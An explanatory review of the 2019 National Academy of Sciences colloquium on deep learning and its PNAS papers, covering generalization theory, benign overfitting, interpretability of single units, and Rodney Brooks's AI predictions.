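# The National Academy of Sciences Colloquium "The Science of Deep Learning" (2019) and Its PNAS Papers

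## The 2019 meeting and what its participants thought could be understood

The US National Academy of Sciences held a scientific meeting called "The Science of Deep Learning" in Washington on 13 and 14 March 2019. Deep learning was the method behind most of the decade's advances in artificial intelligence, but no one could explain why it worked so well, and the meeting was about that question. Some of the speakers then wrote papers, which the Academy's journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), published together on 1 December 2020.

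Each paper from the colloquium represents only its own authors. The Academy also carries out formal studies, in which a committee weighs evidence and agrees on recommendations, but the colloquium had no such committee and issued no agreed findings. The Academy has run colloquia since 1991, as Sejnowski notes in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (2020), one of the papers from the meeting. From February 2001 through May 2019 they were called Sackler Colloquia because a foundation named for Arthur M. Sackler and his wife, Dame Jillian, supported them with a gift in his memory. The deep learning meeting was among the last of that period.

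A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets these adjustable numbers, which are called parameters or weights. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the error and η is a small step size. A network generalizes when it predicts accurately on data it was not trained on. It is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly.

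### Aims and audience

Baraniuk, Donoho and Gavish (2020) write in *The science of deep learning*, their introduction to the papers, that the organizers wanted the meeting to advance both the scientific understanding of systems that engineers had derived by trial and error and the use of those systems in research.

The history that Baraniuk and colleagues tell helps explain both aims. In 2010 no Go program could beat a strong human player, but by 2020 nobody believed that any human could beat AlphaGo. They credit such gains largely to computing power that anyone could rent on demand, engineering teams that the largest technology companies hired from around the world, and the trillions of images and documents that people had posted online. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators used pictures from the web to build ImageNet, a dataset used in annual image-recognition contests. Scientists who insisted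 on formal justification had distrusted neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s, but deep networks began to win those contests by wide and growing margins over kernel methods, a family of techniques that theorists could analyze.

Staff from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Defense attended. The White House had a new AI strategy, the American AI Initiative, which President Trump had established by executive order in February 2019. The initiative supported research, governance, education and workforce training, according to the SC19 supercomputing conference's speaker biography of Lynne Parker, the White House lead on AI policy. Two weeks after the colloquium, Parker (2019) presented the government's plans in *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*, which included a quotation about the combined strengths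 of government, industry and academia.

Baraniuk and colleagues end with an appeal that suited an audience of research funders. They argue that academic researchers could spread deep learning through the sciences, explain its paradoxes, and study how industry's inventions affect society, but that this work would need new funding and people.

### Shashua on driving, Brooks on prediction

Baraniuk and colleagues single out two talks, one of them by Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes sensors and cameras for driverless vehicles. Intel bought the company for $15.3 billion in 2017. In a lecture at MIT that year, Shashua divided the problem of driving into sensing, planning and mapping, according to MIT News.

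Driverless taxis have since become a real service, though they still need human help. Waymo, Google's sister company, operated in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Remote staff guide cars through situations the software can't resolve, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. In Shashua's terms, the main problem was deciding how to proceed rather than sensing, since the cars had detected that the signals were dark.

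The Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics center in Cambridge, England, held a one-day event inspired by the Academy's meeting. Its organizers asked why a change too small for the eye to see can make an image classifier relabel a cat as a fire engine, and whether the same flaw could be dangerous in a self-driving car. The event brought together academics and industry researchers to discuss these questions, as well as medical imaging, approximation theory and optimization.

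Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and has founded several robot companies, gave the other talk. He spoke about why people predict AI badly, what was still hard, and where the field might be "completely off track". His essays from the preceding eighteen months, which he lists in *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss many of the same topics in detail.

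In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), Brooks wrote that people often underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Another common mistake is to confuse performance with competence. A calculus exam is designed for people, so a student who passes can usually do much more with calculus, while a program that passes may be able to do nothing else. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (July 2018), Brooks gave the example of James Slagle's program, which beat MIT undergraduates at freshman calculus in 1961. He was just as wary of videos of robots assembling IKEA furniture, because graduate students have usually unpacked the parts, rehearsed the task for months and stood by to make sure that one run succeeds.

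The essay lists seven abilities that AI systems largely lacked: perceiving the world as people do, handling objects, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things, relating behavior to maps, writing or debugging a program, and bonding with people. Eight years later, Brooks has proved badly wrong about code and text but so far right about robots.

Brooks said AI was "not even in the same galaxy" as the skill programming required. To show why, he took a short C routine, removed every meaningful name and sent it to two colleagues. One compiled it, watched it crash repeatedly and guessed that it was walking down a list. The other worked out on paper that it reversed the list in place. Brooks argued that no AI system could do anything similar, because if one could, every programmer would already have it in their editor. Programmers now do have such tools in their editors, and AI systems write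 most of the code at the leading AI companies. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) grudgingly acknowledges "real progress" with coding assistants but calls the field narrow.

AI has made similar progress in reading. Brooks borrowed some test questions from the researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Large language models (LLMs), deep networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now routinely answer questions like that. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks complains instead that such models produce what sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. The complaint is fair, but it does little to support his 2018 forecast that no AI would meet the requirements for an MIT degree for more than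 fifty years. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

The record is very different for physical skills. The gripper that Brooks programmed at Stanford in 1977 had two parallel fingers, and so did the one his company was selling in 2017. By January 2026, suction grippers had become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles, but hands with jointed fingers had improved only slowly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from the summer of 2026, Brooks found no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered American home. No one had reliably demonstrated a robot that helps an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed or using the toilet.

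Brooks grades his own predictions, so his results should be treated with some caution. Many of his forecasts say "no earlier than" a given year, and these come true if nothing happens. He also counts as a success his 2018 prediction that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already in print. He says LLMs are that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The timing was good, and the key paper had appeared in 2017, but LLMs are deep networks, so what arrived in 2023 was not beyond deep learning.

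Brooks has also kept to his view that adoption is slow. He wrote in 2026 that reshaping the world's economy with a new technology takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime". This still looks sound for driverless cars and household robots, but coding assistants, by his own account, changed rapidly within about a year.

In *Steps Towards Super Intelligence* (2018), an Oxford lecture four months before the colloquium, Brooks asked what researchers might be getting completely wrong and why human-level AI could be centuries away. He had already mocked the idea, in the similarly titled *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, that after 62 years of trying the field was finally about to make every breakthrough it needed. Two months after the colloquium, he recorded a conversation for the website Edge titled "The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor" (Brooks, 2019). The title suggests that he doubted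 whether minds should be treated as computers.

In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks makes a more specific criticism. Today's networks still use a model of the neuron that researchers worked out between 1943 and 1960, and neuroscientists have since learned how primitive it is. He expects many attempts to replace it over the coming decade and no clear winner by 2036. But AI built on this model has already gone well beyond the limits he predicted in 2018, so the model's age proves little. His argument about cost is better, which is that training a new network can cost billions of dollars and the result is too big for a phone or a cheap robot.

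### Sejnowski's case for a theory

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s, also thinks the model neuron is crude, but he expects mathematicians to work out why large networks succeed. He had seen a premature judgment hold the field back. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can learn only a limited class of distinctions, and they doubted that anyone would find a way to train several layers. Many researchers took this doubt as final and abandoned the field. In the 1980s Sejnowski and Geoffrey Hinton introduced a learning method that did train several layers, and a more efficient one, backpropagation, appeared around the same time.

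Those early networks were tiny by later standards but had orders of magnitude more parameters than traditional statistical models. According to theorems in statistics, they should not have generalized from the small training sets then available. For reasons nobody could explain, they generalized surprisingly well in practice, with nothing more elaborate than weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero during training.

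Training was just as puzzling. One can picture the error as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every parameter. A network's landscape is nonconvex, which means it can contain many separate valleys, and a method that only goes downhill might stop in a shallow valley far above the lowest one. Gradient descent rarely got stuck this way. The error would hardly change for long stretches and then drop sharply.

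Sejnowski explains this through the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. Wherever the ground is level, it curves up or down along each independent direction. Such a point traps gradient descent only if the ground curves up along all of them. If it curves down along even one, the point is a saddle, and gradient descent can escape in that direction. If a fair coin toss decided each curvature, one level point in four would be a trap with two parameters, and one in 2 to the power of a million with a million parameters. The curvatures of a real network are not independent coin tosses, but Sejnowski, relying on 2014 work by Razvan Pascanu and colleagues, holds that most level points in these landscapes are saddles. Saddles would also help to explain the long flat stretches, because the slope near a saddle is slight.

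Overparameterization also helps by allowing a great many parameter settings to solve the same problem. Training runs that start from different random points produce different networks, all of which perform well. Sejnowski describes this as a change from looking for a needle in a haystack to having "a haystack of needles".

This better explains how training reaches a low error than why the trained network works well on new data. A network that had memorized its examples would also have a low training error, and many of the solutions that training can reach might be of this kind. Sejnowski leaves open why so few examples suffice for so many parameters, and why stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time, finds useful functions more effectively than other methods. He also asks how large the set of good solutions is, whether its members are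 related, and which features of a network's design favor generalization. *Theoretical issues in deep networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2020) and a paper by Peter Bartlett and his co-authors address some of these questions.

Sejnowski's remarks on size still hold. With many AI algorithms, computation increases far faster than the size of the problem. With deep networks, the computation needed for training rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, and performance kept improving as engineers added layers. No one had known in the 1980s that this would happen. The paper's numbers, however, are long out of date. Sejnowski wrote that the largest networks were "reaching a billion weights", about as many as there are synapses in one cubic millimeter of cerebral cortex. By January 2026, Brooks put the number of weights in the hundreds of billions. By Sejnowski's measure, that is still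 equivalent to only a few hundred cubic millimeters, or roughly a thousandth of the human cortex.

Sejnowski compares deep networks to the series that Joseph Fourier introduced in 1807, which represent a function as a sum of waves. Fourier could not prove that his sums converged, and mathematicians questioned whether they counted as functions. Engineers still used them to solve the heat equation and other practical problems, and the effort to understand them eventually led to deep results in functional analysis. The comparison is encouraging, but it does not prove that deep learning will have a deep theory, because many useful techniques never acquire one. Researchers still disagree about whether it will. In 2026 Imbue, an AI company that funds such research, published an interview with Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, who with twelve co-authors argue that there will be a scientific theory of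 deep learning. Their interviewer called the claim "a little bit controversial in the field".

Sejnowski thought general intelligence would require more than a theory of existing networks. Deep learning had copied the cerebral cortex, and he believed autonomous systems would also need ideas from other parts of the brain. The basal ganglia support learning from reward. The cerebellum predicts the sensations a movement will produce. During sleep, the brain replays the day's events and fits them into long-term memory without erasing older memories. An idea from dopamine neurons had already proved useful. These neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the same calculation helped AlphaGo beat the world champion Ke Jie in 2017.

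Sejnowski also suggested self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting part of its data from the rest, calling it "a promising direction". LLMs, the largest advance after 2019, learn this way from text, and their rise owed more to scale than to copying another brain region. His warning about memory still applies. Brooks noted in January 2026 that an LLM has no updatable memory beyond the text it is processing, and that researchers were still trying to add one.

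### The papers

Nine papers follow the introduction in the issue. One is Sejnowski's, and two are on theory. David Bau and Christopher Manning, each with co-authors, examined what networks represent internally. Vegard Antun and colleagues tested networks that reconstruct medical images. Kyle Cranmer, André Barreto and Jon Kleinberg, also each with co-authors, wrote about uses in science, planning and law, respectively.

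| Authors | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baraniuk and colleagues | Why hold a meeting on the science of deep learning? | Practice had outrun theory, which opened work for academic researchers |
| Sejnowski | Why do deep networks work when older theory suggests they should not? | High-dimensional geometry explains part of it; generalization remains open |
| Poggio and colleagues | What can deep networks represent, and what does training favor? | Depth helps with functions composed of simpler local ones; gradient descent itself limits complexity |
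| Bartlett and colleagues | When can a model fit noisy data exactly and still predict well? | In linear regression, when the data have very many unimportant directions |
| Bau and colleagues | Do single units in image networks match recognizable things? | Many match objects that nobody had labeled for the network |
| Manning and colleagues | Do language models learn grammar without instruction? | Much of a sentence's structure can be recovered from their internal activity |
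| Antun and colleagues | Are networks that reconstruct medical images stable? | Tiny changes in the input can cause severe errors in the image |
| Cranmer and colleagues | How can scientists fit complex simulations to data? | Neural networks make previously impractical inference feasible |
| Barreto and colleagues | Can a system that learns from reward reuse earlier solutions? | Combining earlier solutions can greatly cut the data a new task needs |
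| Kleinberg and colleagues | Can algorithms help to detect discrimination? | Yes, if the law secures access to their data and design |

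## Why networks with more parameters than data can still predict well

Poggio and colleagues divide the theory of deep learning into three questions: which functions a network of a given size can represent (approximation), whether training finds parameters that fit the data (optimization), and why the fitted network also works on new data (generalization). The saddle points Sejnowski describes help to explain optimization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory, still starts from the same three questions.

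### Why depth helps

A shallow network has a single layer of units between input and output. With enough units, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Suppose the function has n inputs and is smooth enough to have m derivatives. To guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, and no better guarantee is possible if smoothness is all one knows about the function. The number of units needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

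Some functions have more structure because they are built from smaller functions. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two, using seven small functions with two inputs each. A deep network can copy this layout, with one group of units for each small function. Each group approximates a function of only two inputs, which takes about ε^(−2/m) units, so a network for n inputs needs about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units in total. Errors pass from one layer to the next, but because the small functions are smooth, a small error in the input causes only a small error in the output.

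With eight inputs, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10,000 units and the deep one about 70, ignoring constants. With sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs about 100 million and the deep one about 150.

The advantage comes from locality, meaning that each group of units handles only a few inputs. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in 2019, are local in this way. They also reuse the same weights at every position in the image, but Poggio and colleagues show that the exponential advantage does not depend on this reuse.

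The comparison is imperfect because the figure of 10,000 applies to the hardest smooth functions of eight inputs, while 70 applies only to functions built from pairs. Poggio and colleagues think shallow networks need exponentially many units for these structured functions too, but they support this with particular examples rather than a proof for the whole class. The deep network's layout must also match or contain the function's, which an engineer would not normally know in advance. It is also unclear why real problems should have such a structure. Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the wiring of the human cortex imposes it on the tasks people care about, but they admit that their arguments for this are not rigorous.

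### How gradient descent limits complexity

These rates show that a good small network exists, but they don't show that training will find it. Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the best solutions of an overparameterized network form large flat regions, and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent makes it settle in the regions with the largest volume. Sejnowski similarly compares the many good solutions to a haystack of needles.

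Their main claim about generalization is for networks that sort examples into two classes. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) is its prediction. Training minimizes the sum of e^(−y f(x)) over the examples, a loss that behaves much like the ones engineers normally use. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights in one layer therefore doubles the output without changing its sign. So if each layer's weights are described by a length and a direction, only the directions affect the predicted class.

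Once the network classifies every training example correctly, increasing the length of the weights always lowers the loss, so the lengths grow without limit while the directions keep changing. Poggio and colleagues rewrote the equations of gradient descent in terms of lengths and directions. They found that the directions can stop changing only at points where they would also stop if every layer's length were fixed at one. Limiting the size of the weights is a classical way to limit complexity, and ordinary gradient descent seems to include such a limit without anyone adding it.

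Any classifier's weights can be rescaled to length one, so fixing the lengths does not by itself rule out any classifier. Training narrows the choice by moving the weights toward particular directions. As the lengths grow, the example closest to being misclassified dominates the loss, so minimizing the loss means moving that example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. That distance is the margin, and classical theory gives better guarantees for classifiers with large margins.

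The argument assumes that the network can fit every training label, that the loss is of this exponential type, and that training converges. Poggio and colleagues list convergence in networks with several layers as an open problem. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites three papers on the question, the earliest of which Poggio and colleagues already knew. These papers found that deep ReLU networks trained by an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps approach solutions with the smallest norm, or equivalently the largest margin. The approach can be extremely slow, and real training stops long before it is complete. Even in a linear model, the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance requires squaring the time.

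Poggio and colleagues report an experiment that gives the idea some support. They trained small convolutional networks from different starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs. All the networks classified the training images perfectly, but their losses on new images differed. After the researchers divided each layer's weights by their length, training loss predicted test loss almost linearly. Another network, trained on the same images with random labels, also fitted its training set perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient descent is biased toward the same kinds of solutions in both cases, so that bias can't fully explain why networks predict well. The data must also contain a pattern that the bias suits.

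### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Real data contain errors, and a network that fits the data exactly also fits the errors. In a well-known 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained image networks until they fitted every label, including many wrong ones, and the networks still predicted fairly well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) call this "one of the key mysteries uncovered by deep learning methodology" and study it in linear regression, perhaps the simplest model where it can happen.

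In Bartlett and colleagues' setting, each response y is a linear function of an input vector x, with unknown parameters θ, plus random noise. There are n examples and more than n parameters, so infinitely many parameter vectors fit the data exactly. They choose the one with the smallest norm, or length, which is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the inputs and y is now the vector of all the responses. This is a natural choice because gradient descent from zero converges to the same solution, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) points out. The excess error is this solution's expected squared error on new data minus that of the true θ.

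The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. Two effective ranks measure how many directions are really left after the strongest k:

r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal p. If one direction has far more variance than the others combined, both ranks are close to 1.

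Let s be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a constant multiple of n. The first s directions count as strong and the others as weak. If s exceeds a certain fraction of n, the average excess error is at least a constant times the noise variance σ², and overfitting does real harm. Otherwise there is a lower bound,

average excess error ≥ (σ²/c) × [s/n + n/R(s)],

and, with probability at least 1 − δ, an upper bound,

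excess error ≤ c‖θ‖²λ₁ × max{√(r(0)/n), r(0)/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) τ² × [s/n + n/R(s)].

Here c is a constant and τ² limits how widely the noise can spread. The same bracket appears in both bounds, so it equals the error from fitting the noise, up to constants. The rest of the upper bound is the error from estimating θ from only n examples. This error is small when the total variance divided by λ₁ is small compared with n.

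Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones. Ignoring constants, noise in the examples adds 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02 times its variance to the prediction error. With only 10,000 weak directions, the figure is 0.11, so in this case removing parameters makes the predictions worse.

The 10/1,000 term is the usual error from estimating ten parameters from a thousand noisy examples. The other term is small because, in high dimensions, the weak parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. To fit the noise in one label, the solution can add a small multiple of that example's weak part, which hardly affects the fit to the others. The weak part of a new example is also almost perpendicular to these additions, so they hardly change the prediction for it.

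A rough calculation gives the same rate. With p weak directions of variance v, the additions have a total squared length of about nσ²/(pv). Multiplying by v gives their effect on a new prediction, nσ²/p, which shrinks as p grows.

The variance v cancels here, but it still matters for estimating θ. If each strong direction in the example has variance 1 and each weak one has variance 0.0001, r(0) is 20 and √(r(0)/n) is about 0.14. If the weak ones have variance 0.01, r(0) is 1,010, which is more than the number of training examples, so the upper bound is of little use.

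Bartlett and colleagues also worked out which covariances make overfitting benign as n grows. For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, the condition is extremely narrow. If the variances fall like 1/(k^α (ln(k + 1))^β), α must be exactly 1 and β greater than 1, so the variances fall only just fast enough to have a finite sum. The range is much wider when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. Overfitting can then be benign even if the variances fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

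### From linear models to networks

Bartlett and colleagues presented this work at the colloquium but were cautious about applying it to deep networks. A very wide network, suitably initialized, behaves during training almost like a linear function of its parameters, and theorists analyze it with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's covariance may well have the slowly falling variances that benign overfitting requires, but the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues called even this wide-network setting "somewhat unrealistic" and left deep networks as an open problem.

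Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) treats linear regression under a weaker condition on the data. But *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* warns against assuming that the result is universal. For example, data with a bell-shaped distribution can behave very differently from other data when the size of the parameters is measured by the sum of their absolute values.

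There are now proofs for some small nonlinear networks. Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that gradient-based training leads to benign overfitting in networks of leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values but do not remove them, if the data have many dimensions. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to two-layer networks of ordinary ReLUs. With few input dimensions overfitting is tempered, meaning the noise does lasting but limited damage, and it becomes benign as the number of dimensions grows. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which a three-layer network's error on clean test data rose almost in proportion to the share of wrong training labels, so fitting noise is not always harmless. Like the linear theory, the proofs show that high dimension is important, but the networks they cover are still far from those used in practice.

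### Is there a mystery at all?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson cites the linear result of Bartlett and colleagues, which shows benign overfitting without a network. Wilson's own example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a simple curve, the polynomial follows it, because the low-order terms are lightly penalized. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the heavily penalized high-order terms and fits the data exactly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no layers, reproduces the results of the experiment with wrong image labels.

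Wilson says the same about double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. Wilson reproduces it with a linear model and traces it back to at least 1989, although researchers often present it as a discovery of the deep learning era.

What these models share is a preference for simple solutions combined with the ability to represent complicated ones. Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, depend on everything a model could fit, so they give useless guarantees for one that can fit noise. Wilson prefers bounds that depend on the solution training actually found. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

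expected error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where P is the weight one gave that solution before seeing the data. Giving more weight to solutions with short descriptions turns this into a statement about compression, in which a network that fits the data and compresses well must also predict well.

With 50,000 examples, keeping the last term to 0.1 requires compressing the description to about 1,400 bits, less than 200 bytes. PAC-Bayes bounds, a more refined version, save bits by considering many acceptable solutions together. Lotfi and colleagues used such methods to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

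Wilson argues persuasively that benign overfitting also occurs outside deep networks and is consistent with statistics. But the bound takes the compressibility of the trained network as given and leaves open the harder question of why training produces networks that compress so well. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks seem to favor simple solutions more strongly, and suggests that such solutions take up more of the space of possible parameters as networks grow.

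On this view, the choice of training method matters less than Poggio and colleagues supposed. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent without random batches did almost as well as stochastic gradient descent, and others in which researchers guessed parameters at random until some fitted the data. The guessed networks generalized about as well as trained ones. The first result suggests that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which Poggio and colleagues used to explain how training finds good solutions, is not essential. It does not affect their account of generalization, which holds for gradient descent without random batches. The guessing experiments do count against that account, but they are weak evidence about large networks because guessing becomes infeasible as problems grow.

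Wilson agrees that deep networks are unusual in other ways. They learn their own measure of how similar inputs are, one design works on many kinds of data, and paths of low error connect solutions from separate training runs.

### The dispute over a theory of deep learning

In 2019 Poggio and colleagues wrote that a satisfactory theoretical account of deep learning was "beginning to emerge". In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues wrote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one "is emerging", while conceding that understanding "remains primitive". They expect the theory to resemble a branch of physics and call it learning mechanics. Researchers would use it to predict average behavior during training and would test those predictions by experiment, whereas classical theorists look for worst-case guarantees.

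Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence, including exact solutions for simplified networks and analyses of infinitely large ones, which are easier to study. Among the simplified networks, those without nonlinear units learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. An infinitely wide network is either "lazy", with internal features that barely change, or "rich", with features that adapt to the data, depending on how one scales the output as the width grows. The neural tangent kernel describes the lazy case, but Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how much data real networks need, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from linear results.

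Their case also includes simple empirical laws. The error of large models falls as a power of their size, their data and the computation used to train them, though no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents. A better understood law is that, in full-batch gradient descent with step size η, the steepest curvature of the error landscape typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. In a valley of curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa, so the steps overshoot by more and more once a exceeds 2/η. Theorists have since worked out how the shape of the landscape pushes training back toward flatter regions.

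The evidence with the clearest practical value is that engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one, if they use theory to scale the training settings with the network's width. Different designs also often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They accept that LLMs are far beyond current theory but think partial theories can still be useful, as with the learning rate. They also agree with critics that the field needs a theory of data, but say it needs a theory of deep learning too.

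Their reply to the suggestion that AI will understand itself before people do is less convincing. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly work out the theory, but AI's recent record in mathematics makes that less safe to assume. They also argue for continuing because people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow, a reason that does not depend on that forecast.

One skeptical reviewer of the paper partly softened the criticism within days, in a post titled *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had underestimated years of research on infinitely wide networks, which had made predictions that held in practice. But the reviewer still considered the scaling of training settings its main, or only, concrete application so far, and thought the random-label experiments had badly damaged the older PAC-Bayes approaches. Wilson's position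 on PAC-Bayes is stronger, at least for the newer bounds, which are informative for networks trained on real labels and, as they should, become useless when the labels are noise.

A stronger kind of theory would explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why some designs work and which features a network will learn. The reviewer still considers such a theory "far from established", and Simon and colleagues do not claim to have one. They list as an open problem whether deep networks minimize some precise form of complexity, and they note that researchers have characterized the preference for simple functions precisely only in very specific settings.

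## What single units and language models were found to represent

Theory cannot yet predict which features a network will learn. Two of the colloquium's papers directly examined trained image and text networks, looking for features that people would recognize.

### Matching units to visible concepts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. Each unit is a filter that runs over every position in the image, so its activity forms a coarse map of the picture. The last convolutional layer has 512 units.

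To match a unit to a concept, Bau and colleagues first find the level that its activity exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the test images. The positions above that level are the unit's active region. A separate segmentation network then marks where a concept, such as a tree, appears in the same images. The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

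Each unit takes the label of its best match among 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colors. Scores below 4% don't count as a match.

The last layer's units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, often with several units matching the same concept. The training labels named only whole scenes, such as hangars and runways, yet unit 150 responded strongly to airplanes. Bau and colleagues checked this on ImageNet, whose pictures the network had never seen. A cutoff on that one unit's activity separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

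Unit 150 had an IoU of only 9.0%, partly because the active region is always 1% of the total area. A concept that covers 10% of the area therefore cannot score above 10%, and one that covers more than a quarter cannot reach the 4% cutoff. The segmentation network is also far from accurate. Even so, the match is loose. If airplanes also covered 1% of the area, a score of 9% would mean that about a sixth of the unit's active region lay on airplanes, compared with 1% by chance.

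Neuroscientists have since borrowed the method. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, they trained networks to predict brain responses to pictures, then used the same kind of matching to describe what small brain regions respond to.

### Switching units off and on

A unit could respond to airplanes without affecting the network's answers. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero and measured the network's accuracy again without retraining it.

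The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Switching off the four units that mattered most for this task, which were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the network's accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead kept those 20 units and switched off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Other scene classes showed the same pattern.

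*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Some researchers had wondered whether such units were useful at all. The ski resort figures help explain the finding, because they show that a unit can be important to a few classes even when an average over hundreds of classes hides the loss from removing it.

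In the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect on accuracy and then looked at their labels. In an image generator, they chose units by label and then measured their effect on the pictures, which tests the labels better. The generator was a Progressive GAN, a network that learns from unlabeled photographs to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In a version that draws churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

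They also forced 20 door units to high activity at chosen positions. This usually produced a door when the position was on a building, most readily where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited the spot. It almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. The door units therefore cause doors, but only in combination with what the rest of the network computes about the scene.

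The units also help explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those most important to the original and false classes.

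### Units with several meanings

The main objection to explaining single units is that one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues' method could easily miss this, because it keeps only the best-matching concept and the strongest 1% of activity. A unit that responded most strongly to airplanes and a little less to ladders would get the label "airplane".

One concept can also be spread over many units. Turning off the 20 units that best matched trees left almost half the tree area in place. A generator of kitchen images often drew large windows while the unit that best matched windows was inactive. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on networks forming separate, recognizable units, and that nobody yet knows how best to train them to do so.

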